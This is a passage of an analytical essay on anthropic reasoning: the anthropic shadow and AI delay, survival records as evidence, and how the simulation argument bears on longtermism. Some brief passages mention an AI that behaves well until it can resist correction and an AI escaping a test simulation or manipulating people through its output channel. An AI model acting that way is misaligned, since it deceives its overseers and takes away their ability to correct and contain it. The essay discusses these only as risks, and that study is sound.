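### A disaster that saves us

The blogger Karlin (2025) applied the idea to the future in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*. If advanced AI is close and very dangerous, and nobody will learn to control it in time, then most worlds where people survive will be ones where something delayed it. Karlin therefore predicts that before the early 2030s, a catastrophe short of extinction will set AI back by years or decades.

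He thinks it would probably take one of two forms. Terrorists might use AI to create a pandemic so terrible that people everywhere turn against AI, or the United States and China might fight over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced computer chips. He guesses that a conventional war would delay AI by about five years and a nuclear war by several decades. He also gives ordinary reasons for expecting a war, such as China's military build-up and the race to develop AI. At the time, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of a war between the two countries before 2035 at 13%.

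Karlin relies on the strong self-sampling assumption, a version of SSA in which you reason as if your present moment were drawn at random from all the moments in observers' lives. He argues that we probably live in a world that survives, because worlds with a long future contain far more of these moments than worlds that end soon.

This differs from the 2010 claim, which concerns disasters that have happened or failed to happen. We know humanity has survived until now, so it makes sense to ask how that fact affects our view of the past, but we don't know that humanity will survive AI. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom also concluded that the danger is greater than it looks and that our luck could run out, whereas Karlin expects our luck to continue.

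Some invented numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a war that delays AI, and humanity has a 50% chance of surviving AI if the war happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The probability that there is a war and we survive is 10%, and the probability that there is no war and we survive is 8%. Historians in the far future would know that humanity survived, so even before they check any records, they should be about 56% confident that there was a war. We don't know whether humanity will survive, so for us the probability is still 20%.

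The strong self-sampling assumption doesn't close this gap. You already know roughly what year it is, and both kinds of world contain the same number of people living through it, however many come later. If anything, the assumption favours a short future, as in the doomsday argument, and SIA would only cancel that effect, leaving the chance of a war unchanged. Karlin can get further only by adding people who seem to live in our time but don't, such as those in the future ancestor simulations he mentions, and his prediction then depends on the simulation argument as well.

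A LessWrong commenter called Ape in the coat objected that Karlin was describing magic under another name. The commenter argued that few readers would take seriously a claim that God protects civilisation from extinction through the power of the soul, but that they accept such protection when it is attributed to "anthropic shadow". The commenter added that a theory implying we live in a world of prophecy is probably wrong. Karlin partly invites this objection by comparing his theory to a series of fantasy novels in which fate intervenes to prevent the villain's victory.

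Another commenter, avturchin, was more sympathetic but thought the proposed disasters were too small. For the argument to work, the people living without advanced AI after the war would have to greatly outnumber those who lived before it. That would take perhaps a thousand years at roughly our present level of civilisation, so a five-year delay would be far too short. He suggested a world of permanent drone warfare, in which drones destroy every large data centre and chip factory but people can still build more drones in small workshops.

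The two also argued about the distant past. Avturchin noted that life on Earth has lasted about four billion years despite asteroids, supervolcanoes and several near escapes from freezing or overheating. He called this an observable "anthropic miracle". Ape in the coat replied that selection effects explain it no better than divine intervention does. Avturchin has a point if there are enough planets, because some of them will be lucky for four billion years and observers will live on those. But that explains only why we find good luck in our past, and it doesn't make the planet any safer next year.

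Karlin admits that the strong self-sampling assumption may be false, in which case "we could just build AGI and banally die soon afterwards". He also accepts that AI could be safe or a long way off, and that delay might be more dangerous than speed. These are large concessions. The ordinary evidence about Taiwan is a better reason to worry about a war than his anthropic argument.

### Survival is evidence

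In a footnote, Karlin cites Jessica Taylor, a critic of the anthropic shadow, who worked through the Cold War case in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. A cold war has a 99% chance of causing extinction in the dangerous kind and a 10% chance in the safer kind. A billion people live before the cold war and, if humanity survives, another billion live after it. You find yourself living after it.

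| | Dangerous world | Safer world |
|---|---|---|
| Odds beforehand | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that humanity survives | 1% | 90% |
| Share of people who live afterwards, if humanity survives | half | half |
| Odds afterwards under SSA | 1 | 90 |
| Odds afterwards under SIA | 1 | 90 |

The probability that you live in a dangerous world falls from 50% to 1.1% under both SSA and SIA. The two rules give different answers only when the worlds that remain possible have different populations, and here they all contain two billion people. Taylor had expected SSA to support the anthropic shadow if there was only one inhabited planet, but she changed her mind when she did the calculation.

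She also reports Michael Vassar's objection that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, who would rebuild. If nuclear war were very likely, most people who ever lived might live after the first one, and we should expect to find traces of it in the ground. We don't find any, so even someone who rejects Taylor's calculation has reason to doubt that we live in a very dangerous world.

Toby Crisford had already criticised the argument in a post on the EA Forum in June 2022. He had asked the forum in 2019 about the reasoning behind the anthropic shadow, and in the 2022 post he explained why he no longer believed it. He imagined a planet where catastrophes never kill anyone but sometimes turn the sky permanently from blue to green. People who still have a blue sky will, on average, have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate would suggest. They shouldn't raise their estimate of the rate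 to compensate, though the logic of the anthropic shadow implies that they should. Once they have counted the catastrophes in their records, the colour of the sky gives no further evidence about how often catastrophes happen.

Crisford used a game of Russian roulette to argue that survival can be evidence even though people can't observe their own extinction the way they can see a green sky. You pick one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. You pull the trigger on yourself and survive, then have to play again with either gun. If your survival were no evidence about which gun you had picked, you would have no reason to prefer one over the other. But people who keep the same gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while people who switch have only about one chance in 1,000, because switching means using the dangerous gun in one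 of the rounds.

*Anthropically Blind*, another LessWrong critique, also concerns what people should think about dangers they have survived. Its author acknowledged in the comments that the Cold War is an awkward case for this approach because it came before the author's time. You can decide before a game of Russian roulette how you will treat your own survival, but most people alive today couldn't do so before the Cold War. Taylor's calculation avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on what anyone would have planned.

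### Why the mistake is easy to make

Thomas's paper makes the fullest case that humanity's survival does not hide the danger, and it also persuaded readers who had missed the earlier posts. He accepts that survivors tend to find fewer disasters in their past than the true rate would suggest, but their survival is also evidence that disasters are rare. He argues that these two effects cancel out exactly, so we can estimate the risk from the frequency of disasters in the record without adjusting for our survival.

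Suppose a civilisation has lived through eleven periods and had one volcanic eruption in that time, and that each eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone. We can compare two hypotheses about the chance of an eruption in each period.

| | Chance of eruption: 1 in 2 | Chance of eruption: 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Chance of exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% |
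| Chance of both | 0.054% | 3.9% |

Together, the one eruption and the civilisation's survival through eleven periods favour the lower rate by 72 to 1. If you take survival for granted, finding one eruption favours the higher rate by about four to one, which is the effect Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom noticed and the reason their argument is tempting. But a civilisation is about 280 times as likely to survive eleven periods if the rate is low. You would get the same 72 to 1 from a coin that landed heads once in eleven tosses, with no danger to anyone.

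Thomas compares the mistake to ignoring how common a disease is when interpreting a medical test. In his version of the coin example, Jacob tosses a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads. His dog Gemma sometimes barks when she sees heads, but this time she stays quiet. If Jacob hasn't been counting, her silence is some evidence that there were few heads. If he has counted them, it adds nothing. In this analogy, our survival corresponds to Gemma's silence and the geological record to Jacob's count.

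Jacob's case differs from ours because he could have heard the dog bark, whereas we could not have observed our own extinction. To address this, Thomas imagines Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars, where she would have been safe whatever happened on Earth. Jill studies the Earth's history, finds a few eruptions and no extinction, and concludes that eruptions are about as common as they are in the record. Jack has the same records. The only important thing he knows that she doesn't is "I am Jack", which is equally probable whatever the rate of eruptions. So if Jill's estimate is right, Jack is right to make the same one.

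Bostrom's fishing net example is misleading here. If you know that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, its large holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish. Similarly, the fact that people have survived long enough to study their past is evidence about how dangerous that past was. It is easy to overlook this evidence by treating our survival only as a condition for studying the past.

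Thomas relies on the principle he used against the doomsday argument, that your confidence should usually match the known chances, even when the outcome affects how many people will exist. Someone who accepts the doomsday argument may disagree, because they have a general reason to expect a small total population. But that reason would apply to Jill as much as to Jack, and it doesn't depend on the fact that Jack could not have seen his own extinction.

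By the same reasoning, the thirteen collider failures are not evidence that the machine is deadly. If it is harmless and fails one time in five, the chance of thirteen failures in a row is one in 1.2 billion. If it is deadly and equally likely to fail, the chance that it fails thirteen times and we survive is also one in 1.2 billion. The odds that it is deadly therefore stay at a billion to one against. A Martian engineer would only suspect that the machine was less reliable than its builders thought.

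The 2010 paper contains a more general formula that supports Thomas's view. It covers *N* occasions on which a disaster could happen. The disaster has probability *a* each time and kills everyone with probability *b*. The chance that observers survive and find *k* disasters in their past is proportional to:

- *a* to the power *k* × (1 − *a*) to the power (*N* − *k*) × (1 − *b*) to the power *k*

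The terms with *a* are the same as for a coin that lands heads *k* times in *N* tosses. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom plot a case in which a disaster occurs on two of four occasions. The best-fitting rate is exactly one half, so no correction is necessary. This formula includes the probability of surviving, whereas they assume survival in their simpler example.

The term with *b* is useful for thinking about the Cold War. The more close calls we have survived, the less likely it is that each was very deadly. If you start by treating every value of *b* as equally likely, then after *k* close calls the chance that the next one is fatal is 1 ÷ (*k* + 2). After ten, it is about 8%, which is still too high to feel safe about the eleventh.

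Thomas also re-examined two calculations that tried to correct for the shadow. In one, Tegmark and Bostrom had concluded, with 95% confidence, that a disaster such as vacuum collapse happens on average no more than once in 2.5 billion years. Simply counting the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang as evidence gives a figure of 4.5 billion years. The correction was unnecessary but made little difference to the result.

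The other calculation is a 2019 estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall of the risk of human extinction from natural causes. Humanity would be about a million times more likely to survive its 200,000-year history if the annual risk were one in 100 million than if it were one in 14,000. They worried that this comparison might be misleading if a species takes a long time to produce anyone who can study its history. Thomas shows that, in their model, this delay makes no difference. Our long history is something we discovered about our past, and it is good evidence that the risk was low.

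### A universe full of planets

Defenders of the anthropic shadow have one argument left. If there are a vast number of inhabited planets, some will survive no matter how dangerous the universe is. Perhaps the existence of survivors is then unsurprising, and we learn nothing about the danger from being among them.

Crisford found that this possibility also requires an unusual reference class. Suppose the universe contains many planets like the one in Taylor's example, all with the same risk, and that each surviving planet has as many people after its cold war as before it. Of every 100 planets, all 100 have people before their cold war. Only one has people afterward in a dangerous universe, compared with 90 in a safer one.

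| Rule | Dangerous universe | Safer universe | Odds for the safer universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, counting only people after their cold war | all | all | 1 to 1 |
| SSA, counting everyone | 1 in 101 | 90 in 190 | 48 to 1 |
| SIA | 1 | 90 | 90 to 1 |

You get the anthropic shadow only if you leave out people at other stages of history. If you count everyone, survival is still strong evidence of safety, though the doomsday argument lowers the odds below 90 to 1 because a dangerous universe contains fewer people.

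The narrow reference class avoids Taylor's result only if there are many inhabited planets and they all face the same unknown risk. If there is only one inhabited planet, Taylor's calculation still gives 90 to 1. If dangerous and safe planets exist in the same universe, 90 of every 91 surviving planets will be safe, so you should expect to be on one of those. A danger that comes from the laws of physics, such as a collapse of the vacuum, might be the same everywhere. This is much less plausible for nuclear war, which depends on the character and politics of whoever has the weapons.

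The narrow class is also hard to define. People on other planets might count as being at our stage if their planet is 4.5 billion years old, if life there is as old as life here, or if they have had language for about as long. One suggestion is to include only people who think about anthropic arguments, most of whom began doing so after the Cold War. This happens to give the desired answer, but it is hard to see why an interest in these arguments should determine what people can infer from the Cold War about nuclear weapons.

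Bostrom wrote in *Anthropic Bias* that an anthropic argument is scientifically respectable only if its conclusion doesn't depend too much on the choice of reference class. He used this test against the doomsday argument. The anthropic shadow also fails this test, and Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom don't defend the reference class their conclusion needs.

### What can a record of survival show about AI?

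Without the anthropic shadow, humanity's survival is evidence like any other, and its strength depends mostly on how long the record is. If the annual risk of natural extinction were one in 10,000, the chance of our lasting 200,000 years would be about two in a billion, which is a good reason to believe the risk is lower. The record of avoiding nuclear war is much shorter, at about eighty years. If the risk were 10% a year, the chance of avoiding a nuclear war for that long would be only 0.02%. But at 1% a year the chance would be 45%, so the record is only weak evidence that the risk is zero rather than 1%.

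For a new technology, the survival record is even weaker evidence of safety. If a technology had a 50% chance of killing everyone each year, people would still have about a 6% chance of surviving its first four years. That isn't a reason to believe the risk is 50%, but four years without a disaster can't do much to refute someone who already believes it is.

These calculations also assume that the risk stays the same. That may be roughly true of asteroids, but it isn't true of AI, because developers keep replacing their systems with more capable ones. Several safe years with a weak system show that the system was safe, but they are weaker evidence about a successor that can do things it could not. Our 200,000 years without extinction provide almost no evidence about the risk from AI, because computers did not exist for nearly all of that time.

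The absence of very powerful AI so far isn't a bad sign either. In the collider discussion, a commenter asked whether humanity's failure to build a superhuman AI implied that building one would kill us. Carl Shulman replied only "No." Building one is difficult whether or not it would be deadly, so we would expect many years of failure in both cases.

The most useful part of the record is the accidents that people survive. Survivors can count these, and Thomas's argument implies that they don't need to adjust the count to allow for worse accidents that would have killed them. Estimating the chance of a fatal accident from that count is harder. Scientists can extrapolate from the sizes of many craters to the chance of a larger asteroid impact, but the worst AI failures might not be larger versions of the common ones. A system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist correction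 would cause no series of smaller accidents to extrapolate from, so people would have to find the problem by studying the system itself.

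## If we may be simulated, is work for the long-term future worth less?

The case for longtermism depends on the future being long and on our being able to affect it. If most people with experiences like ours live in short simulations, most of them can't affect the long-term future, because their simulations will end before anyone settles another planet. They can still help the people around them, and if someone in every simulation makes the same choice, that help happens many times over. The simulation argument could therefore make helping people now more important, even to someone who doesn't expect humanity to die out soon.

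Robin Hanson wrote that if few simulations run through all of human history, you should care less about the future and "live more for today". Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, tried to work out how much less in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016). He uses "fanaticism" for the view that the near-term effects of our actions are negligible unless they change the far future. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's online edition of the essay, he thinks he held roughly this view until about 2013, when he began developing the argument.

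### Tomasik's calculation

Tomasik compares two ways of helping animals. You could replace lawns with gravel, so that fewer insects live and suffer there in the next few years. Or you could spread the idea that it is wrong to run detailed simulations of ecosystems, which might prevent far more suffering in the distant future. His unit is the "sent-year", the amount of experience in one year of a typical human life today. He uses five variables:

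- *N*: the sent-years that an average civilisation on the brink of colonising space will go on to produce
- *E*: the sent-years on Earth over the next century or two
- *T*: how much more it matters to influence a sent-year in the far future, when experiences may be more intense and easier to control
- *D*: a discount for the difficulty of having the effect you intend so far ahead
- *F*: the share of all future sent-years that belong to simulations of planets on the brink of colonising space

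*F* covers only simulations in which most of the people and animals really exist. Hanson imagines a guest from the future attending a simulated party at the turn of the millennium. The computer simulates only the partygoers, and if the guest goes for a walk, the computer may replace them with people on the next street. A donation to a distant country would help nobody in such a simulation.

Suppose there is one real Earth and three simulated ones. Tomasik first applies SSA, with a reference class of people who think they live on Earth before space colonisation. You then have a one in four chance of being real. An action aimed at the far future works only if you are real, so it loses three quarters of its value, while an action aimed at the near term keeps all of its value. He then repeats the calculation using Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, which doesn't ask which person you are.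 If all four copies of you choose alike, the far-future action works once and the near-term action works four times, so the value of the far-future action relative to the near-term one again falls to a quarter of what it was.

If simulators also simulate each species in proportion to how many such civilisations exist, both methods lead to the same formula:

- long-term value ÷ short-term value = *T* × *D* ÷ (*E*/*N* + *F*)

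Without simulations, *F* is zero and the ratio grows in proportion to *N*, so work for a big enough future beats any work for the present. But Tomasik thinks *E*/*N* may be less than 10^−30. If *F* is much larger than that, *E*/*N* hardly matters and the ratio is roughly *T* × *D* ÷ *F*, which doesn't depend on the size of the future.

His estimates are guesses, as he says. He sets *T* at 10^4 because one ten-thousandth of future experience might be a hundred million times as intense as ours. He sets *D* at 10^−3, reducing it by a factor of ten because we are much less sure whether an action will do good or harm in the far future, and by a factor of a hundred because later generations or an AI may undo what we achieve. He sets *F* at 10^−6 by supposing that simulations of the past make up one ten-thousandth of future experience, and that 1% of this is set in a period like ours.

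The far future then matters 10^7 times as much as the near term. Without simulations, the same estimates would give a ratio of at least 10^31. So Tomasik doesn't conclude that we should all work on short-term problems, but he thinks the question is open because other reasonable estimates could bring the ratio below one. For example, if future experiences are no more intense than ours, *T* is 1 and the ratio falls to 1,000. If our influence on the far future is also a thousand times weaker than he assumes, the ratio falls to 1, and the far future matters no more than the near term.

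### Why a bigger future stops helping

In a simpler version, suppose an act raises the chance of a good long-term future by δ, and that this future would be worth *V* lives. The act also brings a short-term benefit worth *s* lives. Without simulations, its long-term value is *V*δ ÷ *s* times its short-term value.

Now suppose that for each real history there are *M* short simulations, and that someone in each of them does what you do. The short-term benefit happens *M* + 1 times and the long-term benefit happens once:

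- ratio = *V* × δ ÷ ((*M* + 1) × *s*)

A richer future can afford more simulations, so *M* probably depends on *V*. If people spend a fraction *f* of the future's resources on simulations, and each simulation uses resources that could have supported *c* lives, then *M* is *fV* ÷ *c*. When *M* is large, *V* cancels:

- ratio ≈ *c* × δ ÷ (*f* × *s*)

Let *V* be 10^30 lives, δ be one in ten billion and *s* be ten lives. Without simulations, the ratio is 10^19. If a billionth of the future's resources are used for simulations, and each simulation uses resources that could have supported a trillion lives, there are a billion simulations and the ratio is 10^10. If the future is a million times larger, there are a million times as many simulations, so the ratio is still 10^10.

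In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, the philosopher Preston Greene cites a conservative estimate that a computer could simulate the whole of human history a million times every second. At that rate, a billion simulations would take about 17 minutes.

Work for the long term is still worth much more in this example. Even if a tenth of all resources went on simulations, the ratio would be 100. But longtermists can no longer answer every doubt about δ by pointing to the size of *V*. If an act is far less effective than hoped, and δ is 10^−20, the ratio without simulations would still be a billion because the future is so large. With a billion simulations, the ratio would be one, and assuming a larger future wouldn't raise it.

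### What if nobody runs simulations?

So far the example has assumed that the billion simulations exist. If you think there is only a 50% chance that anyone runs them, and that otherwise there are none, then how you reason about your own position matters a great deal.

Under SSA, the extra people in the world with simulations don't make that world any more probable. The chance that simulations exist stays at 50%. You are certainly real if they don't exist and almost certainly simulated if they do, so you have about a 50% chance of being real. If you count only the effects of your own choice in your own world, the long-term value of your act is halved and its short-term value is unchanged. The ratio of long-term to short-term value therefore falls from 10^19 to 5 × 10^18, which hardly matters.

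SIA gives the world with simulations a billion times as much weight, because it contains a billion times as many people in your position. Your chance of being real is then about two in a billion, and the ratio falls to 2 × 10^10.

You get the same figure by counting copies, without asking whether you are real. There is one real history whether or not anyone runs simulations, so the long-term benefit is the same either way. The short-term benefit happens once if there are no simulations and about a billion times if there are, or 500 million times on average. Dividing 10^19 by 500 million gives 2 × 10^10.

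| Chance that anyone runs the simulations | SSA, counting only your own world | SIA, or counting all your copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10^19 | 10^19 |
| 1% | 9.9 × 10^18 | 10^12 |
| 50% | 5 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^10 |
| 100% | 10^10 | 10^10 |

In the middle column, the possibility of simulations can only take away some of the long-term benefit. It can't add to the short-term benefit, because you help one world at most. In the right-hand column, even a 1% chance of a billion simulations adds ten million worlds to the average, which reduces the ratio by a factor of ten million.

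Tomasik treated the mix of real and simulated people as known, which is why he found that SSA and copy-counting agree. He recognised a possible objection: we might not be in a simulation, and if we aren't, the stakes are so high that the far future dominates anyway. He answered that this might work if you see yourself as only one of your copies, but not if your decision determines what all of them do. A follower of SSA who treats the copies' decisions as linked would also get 2 × 10^10. The dispute is therefore as much about decision theory as about probability, and to keep the figure in the middle column, a longtermist has to reject both SIA and linked decisions.

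### Are we almost certainly simulated?

Bostrom put the probability that he lives in a simulation at only about one in three. Thomas (2021) argues in *Simulation Expectation* that it should be much higher. Riley Harris summarizes the argument in three premises. The first is that if we are not in a simulation, the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people in worlds like ours is very high. The second is that the fact that we live in such a world includes almost all the relevant evidence we have. The third is that if the first two are true, we very probably live in a simulation.

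Suppose that if you are real, there is a one in a thousand chance that our descendants will simulate a billion people like us for each real person, and otherwise they will simulate none. The expected ratio is then a million simulated people to each real one. Thomas proves that the odds that you live in a simulation are at least a million to one, even though you thought it very unlikely that our descendants would run any simulations.

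The reasoning behind this surprising result is short. In any world that contains both kinds of people, your chance of being simulated is your chance of being real multiplied by the ratio of simulated to real people. Averaged over all such worlds, your chance of being simulated is your chance of being real multiplied by the expected ratio. Worlds in which everyone like you is simulated can only raise the odds that you are simulated.

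Carlsmith objects that Thomas accepts the lesson of Bostrom's argument but then fails to apply it. If a world with a billion simulations contains hardly any real people, then learning that you are real should make you doubt that you live in such a world. In the 50% example, a follower of SSA who learned that they were real would lower the chance of a billion simulations from 50% to about one in a billion. The expected ratio would then be about one to one, and Thomas's proof would only show that their odds of being simulated were at least even, which they already believed.

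A follower of SIA who learned the same thing would still think there was a 50% chance of simulations, so the expected ratio would be 500 million to one. Thomas's first premise is therefore easy to accept under SIA, but someone who starts with SSA and a 50% chance of simulations should reject it. However, people who estimate whether our descendants will run simulations usually assume that we are real, and if the 50% was that kind of estimate, the premise follows.

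Thomas's other premise depends on what counts as our evidence. Our world seems to be more than ten billion years old and to have been mostly lifeless. A simulated world would probably only look that way, so our evidence favours our being real if it includes the fact that the world really is that old, but not if it includes only how the world looks.

### Who counts as a copy?

Carlsmith thinks people often set up the simulation argument badly. In a common version, you start with the ordinary picture of the world, add many future simulations, and conclude that you can't tell which person in it you are. He replies that you usually can, because the original picture already included someone with your exact experiences, down to the books on your shelves. Our descendants will have lost most of these details, so the people they simulate will have different experiences. For example, if the law allowed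 our descendants to simulate only squid people with tentacles, nobody with human arms would wonder whether they were simulated.

Carlsmith doesn't think your bookshelf proves that you are real. For any ordinary story about the world, you can tell a similar one in which someone with exactly your books lives in a simulation, and it seems arbitrary to treat such stories as far less likely before you look at the evidence. He prefers this version of the argument but is wary of it too, because it is unclear which stories are similar enough to count, and very extravagant ones might outweigh the rest.

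Tomasik's argument partly avoids the bookshelf problem because it only requires your simulated copies to make the same decisions as you. They don't need to have your books. Even if you knew that you were real, a billion simulated people who think as you do would give to charity when you did.

But there may not be a billion copies of you. Tomasik assumes that a full simulation of the Earth in 2016 would contain about seven billion people, one of whom is you. Simulators who worked from incomplete records, or deliberately varied the past, would reproduce most of us inaccurately. If only one simulation in a million contains somebody whose choice about charity follows yours, a billion simulations contain a thousand copies of you, and the ratio in the example rises from 10^10 to 10^16.

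Katja Grace doubts that confused simulated people outnumber real ones. In a discussion of her post *Are we so good to simulate*, a commenter supposed that each real civilisation simulates 100,000 others, of which only 100 wrongly believe they are real. Most civilisations would then be right about their status, but of the 101 that believed they were real, 100 would be wrong. Grace replied that she was questioning whether there would be 100 confused civilisations for each real one, since running a confused simulated person takes about as much computing power as running one who isn't confused. Her doubt is reasonable, because simulating the past is one of many things a future civilisation could do with its computers, and nobody knows how it would choose.

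Tomasik admits that *F* could be close to 100% or below 10^−15. If it were 10^−20, his ratio would be 10^21 and longtermists would have little to worry about. But anyone who counts copies has to average over the possibilities, and the average depends mostly on the cases in which *F* is large. For example, a 0.05% chance that future civilisations devote 20% of their experience to simulations of the past is enough to give his share of one ten-thousandth for such simulations. The result therefore depends on how you judge a very unlikely scenario, a weakness critics also see in longtermism.

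You could also deny that the copies matter. If simulated people aren't conscious, you know that you aren't one of them, and your copies' actions help nobody. But Tomasik points out that most minds in a very large future would probably be digital too, so the future would be worth much less. You could instead argue that a billion nearly identical people who receive the same help matter little more than one. That would undo the multiplication, provided the far future contains more varied lives. Tomasik finds this view implausible and expects simulations to differ in their details anyway.

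### Acting as if you are real

Tomasik quotes Michael Vassar's reply that most people who believe they are Napoleon are in mental institutions, but anyone who believes it should still act like Napoleon, because their actions matter enormously if they are right. Likewise, the people who are really at the start of history have far more influence on how things turn out than their simulated copies, so perhaps both the real people and the copies should act as if they are real.

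The reply is correct, but the ratio of 10^10 already takes it into account. In the example with a billion simulations, the one real person's long-term work saves 10^20 lives on average, while the short-term work of all the copies together saves only 10^10. That is why long-term work is still worth more even though you are almost certainly in a simulation, but the reply doesn't restore the original ratio of 10^19.

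A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Solomonoff prior is malign is a special case of a simpler argument* goes further and suggests giving up the idea that there is a fact about where you are. On this view, you exist in many places at once, and each of your actions has a lasting effect in only a few of them. How much weight to give those few depends on what you care about. Someone who cares only about lasting effects would ignore the simulations completely, but would then also have to ignore real help to simulated people, who are still real people, and an altruist would find that hard to accept.

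Simulated people might have long-term influence too, if some simulations run for billions of years. But a civilisation can't simulate more experience than its computers can produce. Tomasik argues that the simulated far futures we affect should therefore add up to less than the real ones, unless simulators elsewhere are unusually interested in us. He also expects short simulations to be much more common than long ones, as short-lived programs are today.

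In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Wei Dai raises the possibility that our universe is being simulated in other universes with far more computing power, and that we might be able to escape some of those simulations, for instance by exploiting a software flaw. Simulated people would then have the most at stake. This idea is hard to act on because we don't know which actions would make escape more likely. It also invites the same reply as other arguments from enormous stakes, since someone can always imagine a richer universe.

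Our simulators might learn something from us, which would give a simulated person some influence outside the simulation. Tomasik thinks this is a weak consideration. A civilisation that wanted scientific discoveries would do better to use an advanced AI than to simulate billions of primates, and one simulation among many adds little to what the simulators know. The simulators might also have goals we would not want to advance.

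### Restarts and shutdowns

Tomasik began thinking about the subject after reading Pablo Stafforini, who had argued that human extinction is much less serious than it seems if our descendants might run simulations of their ancestors. One possible reason is that the simulators could restart the program if the simulated people destroyed themselves.

A restart would be no help if the people who destroyed themselves were real. Even in a simulation, it would create new people and not save the ones who died. Whether a restart happens also depends on what the simulators want, which we can hardly guess. Most of the simulated characters that humans have created so far live in video games, and they couldn't learn from their surroundings why people play.

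Greene considers the opposite danger, that the simulators will shut us down. Every calculation in a simulation runs on the simulators' computers, including those in any simulations that the simulated people run. If a billion simulated civilisations each started a billion simulations of their own, they would soon overwhelm those computers. Programmers today usually end a runaway program. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that simulators might end our simulation just before we became an advanced civilisation, because of the computing power needed to continue it.

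The simulators could instead change the program, for example by altering the laws of physics so that our most powerful computers fail. Greene replies that this would spoil a simulation designed for research. Researchers who wanted to know what caused the First World War would have to run the period many times with slightly different starting conditions, and the results would be useless if the people or the physics stopped being realistic. But it would be simpler for the simulators to run the program more slowly, which nobody inside would notice.

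In Greene's main example, a computer scientist called Margaret has written a program that simulates millions of versions of her past. To prevent simulations within simulations, it ends any run in which the simulated Margaret decides to use the program. Margaret would love to see the results, but if she is already in a simulation, starting the program will kill her. If all the Margarets decide alike and they choose to start it, there are millions of simulated Margarets, nearly all of whom are about to die. If Margaret is the kind of person who refuses, the real one never runs the program, the simulated ones never exist, and she is safe.

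Greene concludes that anyone thinking of building such simulations should take this risk into account, and that it is a reason to doubt they are worth building. In 2012 a group of physicists proposed experiments to look for signs that our universe is a simulation, and Greene sees a risk in those too. Both worries depend on our simulators thinking like present-day programmers, as Greene acknowledges, and on their having no easier way to save computing power.

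Greene agrees with Bostrom that being about to start such simulations would be strong evidence that we live in one. Thomas denies that running simulations must be evidence that we are simulated. If simulators nearly always stop a simulation before its inhabitants run their own, then a civilisation that has run a billion simulations and still exists is probably real. The two claims are compatible in Margaret's case because her evidence changes when she starts the program. She is probably simulated just before she starts it, but if she still exists afterwards, she is probably real.

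### What this means for work on AI risk

Preventing an AI catastrophe could save everyone alive today, a short-term benefit that most long-term projects lack. With eight billion people on Earth, an act that reduces the risk of such a catastrophe by one in ten billion saves 0.8 lives on average, not counting future generations. A charity that saves ten lives for the same money would save more. But an act that reduces the risk by more than about one in 800 million would save more lives than the charity even in a short simulation, as long as it contains everyone and lasts until the catastrophe would have happened.

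Tomasik's own estimates also favour this work over the projects he had in mind. Part of his discount, a factor of a hundred, is for the chance that later generations or an AI will abandon the values we try to pass on. He notes that people who want to prevent extinction may not need to discount as much, because survival doesn't drift as values do. Without that factor, his ratio rises from 10^7 to 10^9. Tomasik prioritises reducing suffering and would probably prefer that nobody colonised space, so he wouldn't use the larger figure as a reason to prevent extinction.

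Many simulations might end when advanced AI arrives, because it is the most obvious way for a civilisation to start using enormous amounts of computing power and may be the event that simulators most want to study. *Our Reality*, a LessWrong post, proposes that our simulator is a superintelligent AI with a pointless goal, such as making paperclips, and that it runs many versions of our history because it is uncertain what kind of AI people like us will create. According to the post, the simulation ends or restarts once humans lose control to a superintelligence, or if they never build one. This would explain several facts about our situation, the post argues, such as why we are humans and not whales, which have no influence over AI. But we would also be humans with the same influence over AI if nobody were simulating us, so these facts are weak evidence for such a simulator.

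If simulations do end when AI arrives, making AI safe does nothing for the people in them, and even the 0.8 lives drop out of the calculation. Delaying AI would help them by letting them live longer. In the example with a billion simulations, each year of delay would give simulated people about 8 × 10^18 extra years of life, or 10^17 lives of 80 years. But the real future is worth 10^30 lives, so if the delay raised or lowered the real civilisation's chance of a good future by more than one in ten trillion, that effect would matter more. Someone who accepts these numbers should therefore judge a delay almost entirely by how it changes the risk in a real world, just as they would if they had never heard the simulation argument.

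Carlsmith doesn't see why being unusually influential should make someone more likely to be simulated, though people who work on AI might suspect that they in particular are simulated, because they seem to live at such an important moment. He says that on Bostrom's version of the argument, Donald Trump should be about as confident of being in a simulation as a janitor in Des Moines, because a full simulation of our time contains both of them. Simulators might also run small simulations that contain only the important people, but those people would then have few others to help.

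AI research could also lead people to build large simulations. The philosopher Bradford Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, suggests that researchers could use them to rerun the twenty-first century many times and see how often nuclear war breaks out, or to test a dangerous AI in a virtual world before releasing it. The AI might still escape or manipulate people through whatever channel carries the test results out. Saad puts the chance that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible at about 60%, if nothing halts technological progress in the next century. If they do become feasible, he thinks there is about a 75% chance that people or AIs will run thousands of them, perhaps without realising that the minds inside are conscious. Together, these estimates imply about a 45% chance that thousands of such simulations will be run, again assuming that progress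 isn't halted.

That is close to the 50% in the example above, but Saad's estimate covers any simulation with at least tens of thousands of interacting minds. Most of those would look nothing like our world. A virtual office of AI agents wouldn't contain anyone who could mistake it for the Earth in our time, so it would add nothing to *M*. It also wouldn't raise the danger that worries Greene unless it used enough computing power to trouble our simulators. For people who build virtual worlds to test AI, the more pressing questions are whether the AI can escape and whether anything inside can suffer.

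## Did these arguments change what effective altruists worked on and funded?

Longtermists who worry about AI must choose between funding AI safety work now and investing the money so that people in the future can spend more on whatever turns out to matter most. Spending now looks better if we live at what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the hinge of history, a period in which people have unusually great influence over the whole future. Effective altruists have argued since 2019 about whether we do. Like the doomsday argument, the dispute is about how surprised you should be to find yourself living when you do.

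### Is this the most influential century?

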